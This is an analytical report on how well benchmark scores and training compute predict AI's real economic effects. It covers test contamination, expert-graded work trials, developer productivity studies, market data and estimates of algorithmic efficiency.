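Most of the evidence suggests that inflation grows as a test ages, though unevenly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found gaps of 7 and 19 points between older and newer models, so the effect of practice grew over that period. More recently, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output included what appeared to be hidden grading rules on 9 of 63 tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge produced these counts, and the model may have guessed some of the rules. *Benchleaking Is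 Accelerating* offers little other evidence of a trend over time, because its four base models come from four different developers. Two of them lost less than 2 points, so heavy leakage is not universal even among recent models.

Leaked questions distort short-term forecasts more than long-term ones. Late in a test's life, inflation could account for most of the apparent progress, as the 31 nearly impossible problems on SWE-bench Verified suggest. Over the several years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, MMLU scores rose by more than 42 points, and the 7-point effect is about a sixth of that. The leading models' results on GSM1k also show that their arithmetic scores were mostly real. Inflation on a single test is also limited, since no score can exceed 100 percent. A forecaster should therefore discount a recent jump on an old public test much more heavily than the long-run trend across many tests.

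Leaked questions and practice for a test don't change a count of training operations, so a chart of training compute avoids this problem, though many developers don't disclose the figure. But any claim about how much capability that compute produced still rests on test scores. At equal compute, the newer models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' sample scored 19 points higher on GSM8K, but nearly all of this apparent gain in algorithmic efficiency disappeared once every model had the same practice. A forecaster who uses inflated scores to estimate efficiency will overestimate how much capability a given amount of compute will produce.

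### What new and private tests can fix

A newly written test removes the benefit of memorized questions, at least at first, but it does less to remove the benefit of training on similar ones. Every prompt on Chatbot Arena can be new, yet *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can still overfit to the formats and subjects popular there. Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related set of prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and doesn't represent the live ranking.

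Keeping questions private delays leaks, although Akhtar and colleagues found that it has not measurably slowed saturation. The questions are never completely private, because testing a closed model means sending them to its developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues accepted this risk with GSM1k but held back a few unused problems to check for a leak later. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, because outsiders have to trust a private benchmark's owner to check the answer key, whereas they can inspect the tests in SWE-bench Verified themselves.

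Comparing scores on a matched pair of tests, such as GSM8K and GSM1k, lets a forecaster estimate the inflation and subtract it, which a new test alone does not allow. To correct a trend, researchers would have to repeat the comparison at several dates, with new questions each time. Zhang and colleagues had to commission 2,108 problems to end up with 1,205, and those needed only grade-school arithmetic. Matching a test written by specialists would cost far more per question, yet the need is greatest for such tests, because a leak can raise scores most when models still fail many questions.

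## Field trials and market data: whether scores or compute track economic effects

Critics could still complain that benchmark scores are a poor guide to economic effects even if no test question ever leaked. Researchers have examined this complaint using methods progressively less like benchmarks. Some have professionals grade AI's work on realistic assignments, others time people at their own jobs with and without AI, and economists look for effects on the output of firms and whole countries.

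### Professionals grading AI's work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, built a benchmark for OpenAI from ordinary office work. They chose 44 occupations done mostly on computers from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work by models and by professionals.

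The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent, according to the Epoch AI review *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version, which Claude Fable 5 led in June 2026 with a rating of 1932. That version compares models only with each other, so its ratings don't measure how often a model does as well as a person.

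A model that wins 39 percent of comparisons, as GPT-5 did, doesn't save an expert 39 percent of the time, because the expert still has to check its work. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task alone if it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's working time, R is the review time, w is the model's win rate and H is the expert's time without AI. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109 minutes. GPT-5 took only about 4.5 minutes, 90 times faster than a person, but the formula gives 360 minutes for the whole process. The first two rows below use their figures. The other two apply the formula to higher win rates, assuming that M and R stay the same as for GPT-5:

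| Win rate, excluding ties | Expected time | Speed compared with an expert alone |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 464 minutes | 0.87 times |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 1.12 times |
| 60% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 275 minutes | 1.47 times |
| 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

Below a win rate of about 28 percent, using the model takes the expert longer than working alone. Score gains below that level would therefore have no economic value under this way of working, and even a perfect score would make the expert less than four times as fast unless reviewing also became quicker. The formula understates the model's value because experts can often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again, but it also ignores the harm from serious mistakes. Experts judged that about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing answers would be catastrophic if used in real life.

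### From 2.5 to 41 percent of freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects, most of which clients had already paid for. Most came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include animations, architectural plans and product designs, and took the freelancers an average of 29 hours (the median is 11.5). Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good.

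Manus, the best agent in October 2025, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, or about six. These were cheaper than average, so they made up only 1.2 percent of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991). Many failures were basic, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video in place of an eight-minute one.

Scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives 41.3 percent for that model, released in November. Part of the rise to July came from better conditions rather than better models. Brand and Burnham note that the original runs had a one-hour limit. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticized their drafts.

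The first result, 2.5 percent, was a poor basis for a forecast because it was so close to the bottom of the scale. On the score curve that exam designers use, with a slope of 1, going from 2.5 to 15.8 percent takes 2.0 units of capability, while going from 15.8 to 41.3 percent takes only 1.3 and adds almost twice as many points. Although the test was designed to measure whether AI could do freelance work, someone who took the first result as a sign that this was decades away would have been misled.

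Different tests of economic value also produced very different scores. In February 2026, the top score was 74 percent on GDPval, 30 percent on APEX-Agents (which covers banking, consulting and corporate law) and 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham attribute the low score on the Remote Labor Index partly to its long multimedia projects, which current models handle less well than text. The index leans toward multimedia work because evaluators have to be able to judge the results by looking or listening.

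Grading of this kind is expensive, and a cheaper substitute can distort the trend. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on earlier models, which had a combined success rate of 3.3 percent. The judge then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8 percent, while human evaluators gave it 8.3 percent. The judge's scores therefore showed a roughly sixfold rise, when the human scores showed a rise of about two and a half times. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

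Human grading has weaknesses too. Expert graders on GDPval agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues report 94 percent agreement, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree about 95 percent of the time.

### Code that passes tests but not review

Software allows a more direct comparison between test scores and acceptance at work, because each project has maintainers who decide which changes to accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified problems. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. METR adjusted that figure for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68 percent of the human-written fixes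 that the projects had actually adopted. Unlike human contributors, the models could not revise their code after criticism, so the result understates what they could have achieved with feedback.

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, makes this standard part of the score. According to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*, it requires models to solve difficult tasks while meeting the standards of code in real use. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* repeats figures from Anthropic for an early version and for SWE-Bench Pro, which grades by automatic tests alone:

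| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | FrontierCode Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 5.7% |

The models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, but GPT-5.5 scores almost three-quarters as high as Fable 5 on the first and only a fifth as high on the second. Stricter standards may not explain the whole difference, because the FrontierCode tasks could also be harder. On October 27, 2026, Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades a change on whether a maintainer would merge it. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1 percent for Fable 5.2. That score and Fable 5's 29.3 percent come from different versions of the benchmark, so they don't form a trend.

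### Developers who felt faster

Accepted code is only one part of a programmer's job. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to measure whether AI made experienced developers faster overall. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

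The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Even after finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

The models were among the best available at the time on coding benchmarks, so this is strong evidence that a high score doesn't guarantee a gain in every setting. It isn't evidence about most programmers, because these developers knew their code extremely well, their projects had high standards, and they knew much of the context without it being in the files. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and correcting others.

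The gap between felt and measured speed also matters for surveys, which often ask workers how much time AI saves them. The developers in this trial were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

METR began a larger follow-up later in 2025. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models speed developers up materially and that the true gain was probably larger than the estimates. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

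This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on five of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI saves 25 percent of the time overall, but if the developer withholds the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show no saving. Many developers also now run several agents at once, so the elapsed time on one task no longer shows how much they produce in a day. METR is changing its method for both reasons. Finding people willing to work without AI gets harder as AI improves, which makes randomized trials a poor source for a long data series.

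### From more code to more output

Company data cover far more people than trials can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. This is better evidence of real change than a benchmark score, but the order also gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller changes, and the number of changes doesn't show whether customers got twice as much useful software.

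Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in work that MIT Sloan reported in September, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads didn't rise to match. At the upper figure, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. The releases may have been bigger or better, or developers may have written more code that nobody needed. A forecaster who used coding activity to measure output could have overestimated the growth in output several times over.

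The labor market shows effects that a test of full automation can miss. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang on 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. In the job categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7 percent after ChatGPT's release. Clients also chose freelancers less on education, experience and ratings, and more on price. At the end of that period, the best agents still failed on about 96 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The two samples of work differ, and other changes in the market may have contributed. But AI can reduce demand without completing a whole project, since a client can use a chatbot for part of it or hire someone cheaper.

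Demand has also grown in some areas. *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), a study by OpenAI and Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both companies benefit from that finding, which is also compatible with falling demand elsewhere.

For the whole US economy, the clearest effect so far comes from building AI rather than using it. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimated that data center construction had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect isn't larger because most of the construction money goes to imports. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

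### Revenue and prices

People who expect large economic effects soon often cite revenue as evidence. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web. Forecasters in a 2025 survey had underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow. Those who cite revenue argue that customers would be unlikely to keep spending more on a product that only did well on tests.

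Revenue from AI is good evidence that customers expect it to be valuable, but weaker evidence of how much they gain from it. The developers in METR's trial would presumably have paid for a tool that they wrongly believed was saving them time, while many other users gain far more than they pay. The revenue is still small relative to the economy. OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion in November 2026 would be less than 0.2 percent of US GDP even if it all came from American customers. Fortune reported that this figure had barely changed in two months, so growth has not been perfectly steady.

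*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines market prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. It estimates that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026. The prices of individual models fell by only about 7 percent, because most of the improvement came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices.

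The result depends heavily on which benchmarks go into the scale. When Zhu removed six that showed signs of contamination, the ranking of models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.998), but the part of the price decline that came from better models fell by about half under two of three methods for handling measurement error. Estimates across all the methods ranged from 29 to 59 percent a year. This is a practical case of Lewis's objection to benchmark scales, since statisticians adjusting output for AI quality need to know how much better a new model is. Zhu also found no clear decline in the quality-adjusted price of completing a task, because that depends on both the number of tokens (pieces of text) a model uses and the price of each.

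### Why economic effects lag behind scores

The tests give models more clearly specified tasks than people get at work. GDPval supplies all the relevant information in a single request, and neither it nor the Remote Labor Index lets the model ask a client what they meant. Patwardhan and colleagues measured part of the effect by cutting GDPval's instructions to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required teamwork or contact with clients, so even a perfect score on their Remote Labor Index wouldn't mean that AI could do all remote work.

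The maintainers' reviews show that automatic grading widens the gap. At work, someone has to do the checking that a benchmark automates. Brand and Burnham expect professionals to spend more of their time planning, delegating and verifying as AI takes over executing tasks. In the GDPval calculation, reviewing the model's work took more than a quarter as long as doing the task.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. They call AI transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their argument doesn't require scores to level off. Patwardhan and colleagues similarly note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, which is why OpenAI wanted a test that could give earlier warning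 than adoption figures.

The evidence from software fits this view fairly well. Coding activity rose much more than releases, and the firm that ordered its developers to double their output got twice as many code changes. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. The Remote Labor Index is evidence against that, at least for well-specified creative projects, because human evaluators judge the work and the top score still rose sixteenfold in about 13 months.

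If missing context is the main obstacle, economic effects should grow quickly once companies connect models to their files and systems. If organizations are the main obstacle, effects will lag even when models are excellent, and forecasters need to study management and regulation as well as AI. Existing data can't show which obstacle matters more, because models and the companies using them are changing at the same time.

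### What ten times more compute does for a worker

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Yale economist Ali Merali directly tested the link between training compute and workers' productivity. In the first experiment, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 short translation tasks from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Merali randomly assigned each translator either no AI or one of 13 language models trained with different amounts of compute. More experienced translators graded the results, and participants earned a bonus for high grades.

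Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the time per task by 12.3 percent. It also raised grades by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and earnings per minute, including bonuses, by 16.1 percent. All three effects were statistically significant. Translators who had been slower on a first task without AI saved 21.1 percent of their time per tenfold increase, while faster ones saved 4.9 percent.

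This is the best evidence that training compute tracks something of economic value. But the tasks took about ten minutes each, and translation is unusually well suited to language models. Merali (2025), in a second *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, extended the design to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, with tasks that took 26 minutes on average. The effect of compute was about half as large and much less certain:

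| | Translation | Consulting, data analysis and management |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved per tenfold compute | 12.3% (p = 0.001) | about 6% (p ≈ 0.31) |
| Quality of assisted work per tenfold compute | +0.25 points out of 7 | no change (p ≈ 0.85) |
| Time saved per year of model progress | not estimated | 8% (p ≈ 0.04) |

A p-value of 0.31 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 6 percent more time to 16 percent less. A model's release date predicted time saved better than its training compute did. Merali attributes 56 percent of the yearly gain to compute and 44 percent to better algorithms, but the interval is so wide that compute's share could be anything from none to all of the gain. The split also comes from comparing separate regressions on compute and release date. Since newer models tend to use more compute, the compute regression may attribute to compute some of the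 gain from better algorithms.

When the models did the analytical and writing tasks alone, each tenfold increase in compute raised their grades by 0.51 points. The best averaged more than 6 out of 7, compared with 3.52 for people working without AI. But people who used AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, so they improved the work of weak models and made the work of strong ones worse, even though a grade of 5 would have doubled their pay.

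Merali concludes that users limit what a model can contribute. But some participants may not have relied on the model much, since they rated their use of it at 3.59 out of 5 on average. With practice, people might also learn to leave the model's good work alone, which an experiment lasting a few tasks can't show. The models also had no access to tools, so the weak gains on tasks such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it provide little evidence about current agents.

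Merali also used the yearly gain to project that AI will raise US productivity by about 20 percent over a decade:

19.9% of tasks × 175.1% productivity gain × 57% labor share of costs ≈ 19.9%

The middle figure assumes that AI already makes workers 1.81 times as productive and that task times keep falling by 8 percent a year for five years, the midpoint of the decade. Together these assumptions make workers 2.75 times as productive. But the theorem behind the formula applies to the saving in cost, which can't exceed 100 percent. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive needs about 64 percent less time, which gives a gain of about 7 percent. Even with good experimental data, the method of converting time saved on tasks into national output can change a forecast by a factor of almost three.

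### Whether compute is any closer

Neither experiment compared compute with benchmark scores as predictors of productivity. However, the grades that models earned on their own, which resemble benchmark scores, rose with compute while the quality of assisted work stayed flat. On those tasks, a forecaster relying on either compute or scores would have wrongly expected the quality of assisted work to improve.

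Compute appears directly in economic statistics as the construction spending that Furman measured. That spending is the cost of AI, and it would raise GDP for a while even if the resulting models were useless. A count of training operations also leaves out the extra working time and the critic agent that helped models on the Remote Labor Index.

Scores on graded real work are therefore closer to economic effects than compute is. To predict economic effects from these scores, a forecaster still has to estimate how much checking the work needs and how quickly organizations will change. A forecaster who starts from compute must also predict what the model will be able to do. Compute's advantage is its long record, since GDPval and the Remote Labor Index go back only to 2025.

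## Regressions of scores on compute: what a FLOP predicts

A long record of training compute helps a forecaster only if compute predicts what models can do. Researchers have checked this by fitting curves to the compute and benchmark scores of existing models, then testing the curves on models left out of the fit.

### Predicting the next larger model

In 2020, Finnveden projected the benchmark scores of larger models from the results of eight versions of GPT-3. The projections used a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts text) from its size and the amount of training data. Benchmark scores rose as loss fell, so Finnveden fitted an S-shaped curve to the GPT-3 results to estimate a larger model's score, and used the scaling law to estimate the compute needed to train it.

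In 2023, Finnveden compared GPT-4 with curves fitted to GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. GPT-4 scored higher than projected on a test of grade-school science, lower on two tests of language understanding, and about as projected on a test of common sense. On average, it matched the trend. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI had reported results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks, and all four were close to saturation. Finnveden had also expected better training methods to put GPT-4 above the trend.

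The scaling law had changed in the meantime. Under the newer one, known as Chinchilla, models are trained on more data relative to their size and reach a given loss with less compute. Switching to it made the projections more optimistic even before Finnveden added any new models.

David Owen's study for Epoch AI, released in 2023 and published as a paper in 2024, collected results for 36 model sizes from 11 model designs, covering five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen fitted S-curves to the weaker models' scores and used them to predict the stronger models' scores. Over a tenfold rise in compute, the average error was 6 percentage points on BIG-Bench Hard as a whole and 18 points on single tasks. More than half of the single tasks had errors below 10 percent, but a minority, especially multiple-choice tasks, had very large errors.

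An error of 6 points is small enough to help someone plan the next model. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, it rises tenfold in about 17 months, so a ten-year forecast would span about seven tenfold increases. Owen found that the error grew with the distance extrapolated.

Epoch AI later measured how scores rise with compute on two harder tests. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) reports that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP do no better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Above that level, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points. On MATH Level 5, the hardest part of a set of competition math problems, a tenfold increase adds about 17 points, though the results are much more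 scattered. On both tests, newer models outscore older ones trained with the same compute.

### Same compute, different scores

Compute predicts benchmark scores much better within a model family (models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes) than across families. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied 77 models from 21 families. They combined the models' benchmark scores into a few capability measures, the first of which explained nearly 80 percent of the variation. Within each family, this first measure rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9), but families differed in how much capability they got from the same amount of compute.

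Ruan and colleagues then fitted curves to the 47 models trained with no more than 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and predicted the results of the 30 larger ones. On tasks that other researchers had called emergent, capability measures based on scores from easier benchmarks predicted results much more accurately than FLOP did. In a similar test on AI agents, they predicted GPT-4's performance from that of weaker models.

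They also showed how to express a model's capability in FLOP, by estimating how much compute the Llama 2 family would need to match it. This estimate is a benchmark result converted into units of compute, and it can't be calculated for a model that doesn't exist yet. A forecaster who wants to know about 2030 still needs a variable that is predictable in advance, such as compute or the date.

The differences between developers are large. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro. Their regression has the form

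log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

The last three terms capture methods that everyone has adopted by a given date, methods particular to one developer, and whatever is left over for each model. Compute explained only 32 percent of the variation in scores across all 809 models, but it accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. This is because the top model's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared improvements in method were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

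The leftover term shows how unreliable compute is for comparing individual models. Even after adjusting for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. In the regression, a 41-fold difference in efficiency adds 0.79 × log₁₀(41), or about 1.27, to the log-odds. If two models had the same developer, period and compute, one could score 50 percent and the other 78 percent.

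Some of this apparent efficiency may not be real. Microsoft came out as 60 times as efficient as small developers, but it makes the Phi models, which lost points when Scale AI's writers replaced GSM8K with fresh questions. The frontier result may also be skewed, because a sample restricted to models with compute figures can leave out those whose scores compute explains worst. The best model in the sample's last period was GPT-4.5, although o1, released a few months earlier, ranks above it on the joined scale that Ho and colleagues built.

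### Compute against the calendar

A forecaster could also ignore compute and extrapolate scores by release date. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 38 models and six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earlier groups and tested it on the next one. Some methods predicted the benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, either a Chatbot Arena rating or the main component of the models' scores on other benchmarks.

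The table gives the typical error for frontier models in percentage points (the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses):

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through main benchmark component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Compute predicted scores slightly better than release date on the direct route and worse on the other two. This makes sense, because a later release date usually means both more compute and better methods, while a FLOP count measures only compute. Release date's advantage doesn't extend to ordinary models. In a simpler test that included all 38 models, its error was 14.6 points, compared with 10.2 for compute, because developers release small and large models in the same month.

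Each group had few frontier models, so the differences in the table are uncertain. Dates also predict scores only while the causes of progress keep their usual pace. If a chip shortage halved the growth of compute, a forecast based on compute would change, but one based on dates would not.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked whether the relation between compute and scores stays the same over time. Using thousands of open-weight models, they estimated the score that only 2 percent of models should exceed at each amount of compute, then checked the estimates against models from the following period. On four of six benchmarks, the share of models below that score was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent.

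The compute-based curve's average error of 2.2 points refers to the share of models that beat the boundary, not to their scores, so up to twice as many models as intended could have beaten it. A flat boundary that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points. The periods were only about three months apart, and Zhang and colleagues tested each curve only over the range of compute it already covered. The result therefore shows that the relation was fairly stable from one quarter to the next, but not that it would hold for much larger models.

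On MATH Level 5, the relation between compute and the best attainable score wasn't stable even over those intervals, and newer models kept exceeding the boundary. In a separate analysis by model size, the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 percent between the start and end of the data. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15 to 52 percent. Some of the newer models may have used more training data, and so more compute, but a forecaster who treated the early relation as fixed would have badly underestimated later scores in mathematics.

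### The correction that needs a benchmark

The usual remedy is to adjust for algorithmic efficiency, so that a FLOP counts as two if methods become twice as efficient. But researchers measure that efficiency on a benchmark, by comparing the compute that old and new methods need to reach the same score.

The 44-fold gain since AlexNet comes from Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their target was AlexNet's own score of 79.1 percent, which counts a photograph as correct if its label is among the network's five best guesses. AlexNet took 90 passes through the training data. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, took four, and each pass needed half as many operations:

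22 (fewer passes) × 2 (fewer operations per pass) = 44

Over seven years, that is about 1.7 times a year.

The figure is sensitive to the exact accuracy target. AlexNet had already reached 78.8 percent after 62 passes. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a gain of 30 instead of 44, so a difference of 0.3 percentage points changes the result by about a third. The training schedule matters even more. A smoother schedule for the newer networks often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. The task matters too, since the same method gave a gain of 61 in three years for translation.

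Hernandez and Brown estimated the growth in effective compute by multiplying the 300,000-fold rise in training compute that OpenAI had reported by the 25-fold gain in efficiency on ImageNet up to 2018, which gave 7.5 million. Using the efficiency gain in translation instead would have given about 18 million. They described the calculation as speculative and thought 25 was probably too low, because it leaves out the methods that first made a new ability possible. For example, scaling up an older game-playing program to play Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more.

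A chart of effective compute therefore depends on benchmarks even though its axis is in FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that, in practice, researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as the rise in capability that compute doesn't account for. Economists similarly attribute to productivity any growth they can't explain by capital and labor. Anything else that raises scores, including leaked questions and practice for the test, also gets counted as algorithmic progress.

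### Why estimates of efficiency disagree

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate for language models. It used more than 200 measurements of how well models predicted text between 2012 and 2023, and found that the compute needed to reach a given level halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found a gain of about threefold a year, based on the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score with open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

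Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review by Anson Ho, collects them, including one by Scher that follows the least compute needed for each level of capability over time. These are the main ones:

| Source | Basis | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of benchmark scores | 3 times | not given |
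| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Joined benchmark scale | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Least compute at each capability level | 16 times | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ho's overall judgment | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

(Scher's range belongs to his overall guess of 20 times a year, and the first range comes from a later recalculation.)

The agreement on three times a year is weaker evidence than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources with halving times of six to eight months, but one measured text prediction, one measured prices, and the third was a guess by Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic.

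If compute grows fivefold a year for five years, a forecaster who assumes that efficiency triples each year gets about 760,000 times as much effective compute. One who assumes that efficiency grows tenfold each year gets more than 310 million times as much. Cotra's dates were also sensitive to this assumption. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) assumes that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which it calls conservative.

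*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could keep accelerating itself without more chips or human researchers. The outcome depended heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. Research kept accelerating in 85 percent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress, and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

Lack of data is one reason for the disagreement. Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate depends on how much capability a model gains from extra compute when methods stay the same. They could measure this only in three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models each. If k is the gain in capability per unit of log compute, and capability at fixed compute rises by Δb a year, then

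yearly efficiency gain = exp(Δb / k)

With their averages of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, the result is about 6. Using only Llama 2 gives 4, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. Because k is in the exponent, halving it would square the result. Comparisons of individual models can produce even larger errors. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain over a year gives a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

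*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that the statistical method can also be biased, because developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. A developer with better methods might need less data to release a leading model, and a regression would then underestimate how much data helps and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. The 2024 study estimated the effect of data at about 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. Taken at face value, this gap means the estimated growth rate is nine times too high, and correcting it reduces three times a year to about 1.1 times a year. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two figures could differ for other reasons. The bias could also run the other way if the developers with the most data have the best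 methods.

More fundamentally, efficiency may not be a single number. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern improvements from small language models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. For most improvements, the increase was less than a factor of two. The transformer was the exception. The older type of network it replaced, called an LSTM, needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly easy level of text prediction and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, came from the transformer and the Chinchilla balance of data and model size, both of which matter more as models grow.

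*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a simple formula for an extreme case of this:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A stays at 1,000 while T rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 100 to 10,000. Dividing capability by compute, which is the usual method, gives a tenfold improvement in efficiency, from 10 to 100, though the algorithms didn't change. If compute then stopped growing, further improvements in A would add nothing.

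This means that efficiency gains might slow when compute growth does. A forecast that multiplies compute by a fixed yearly efficiency gain would miss that. The evidence is thin, because Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at no more than about 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^23. Anson Ho's review suggests that better training data may explain more of the recent gains, since capabilities kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

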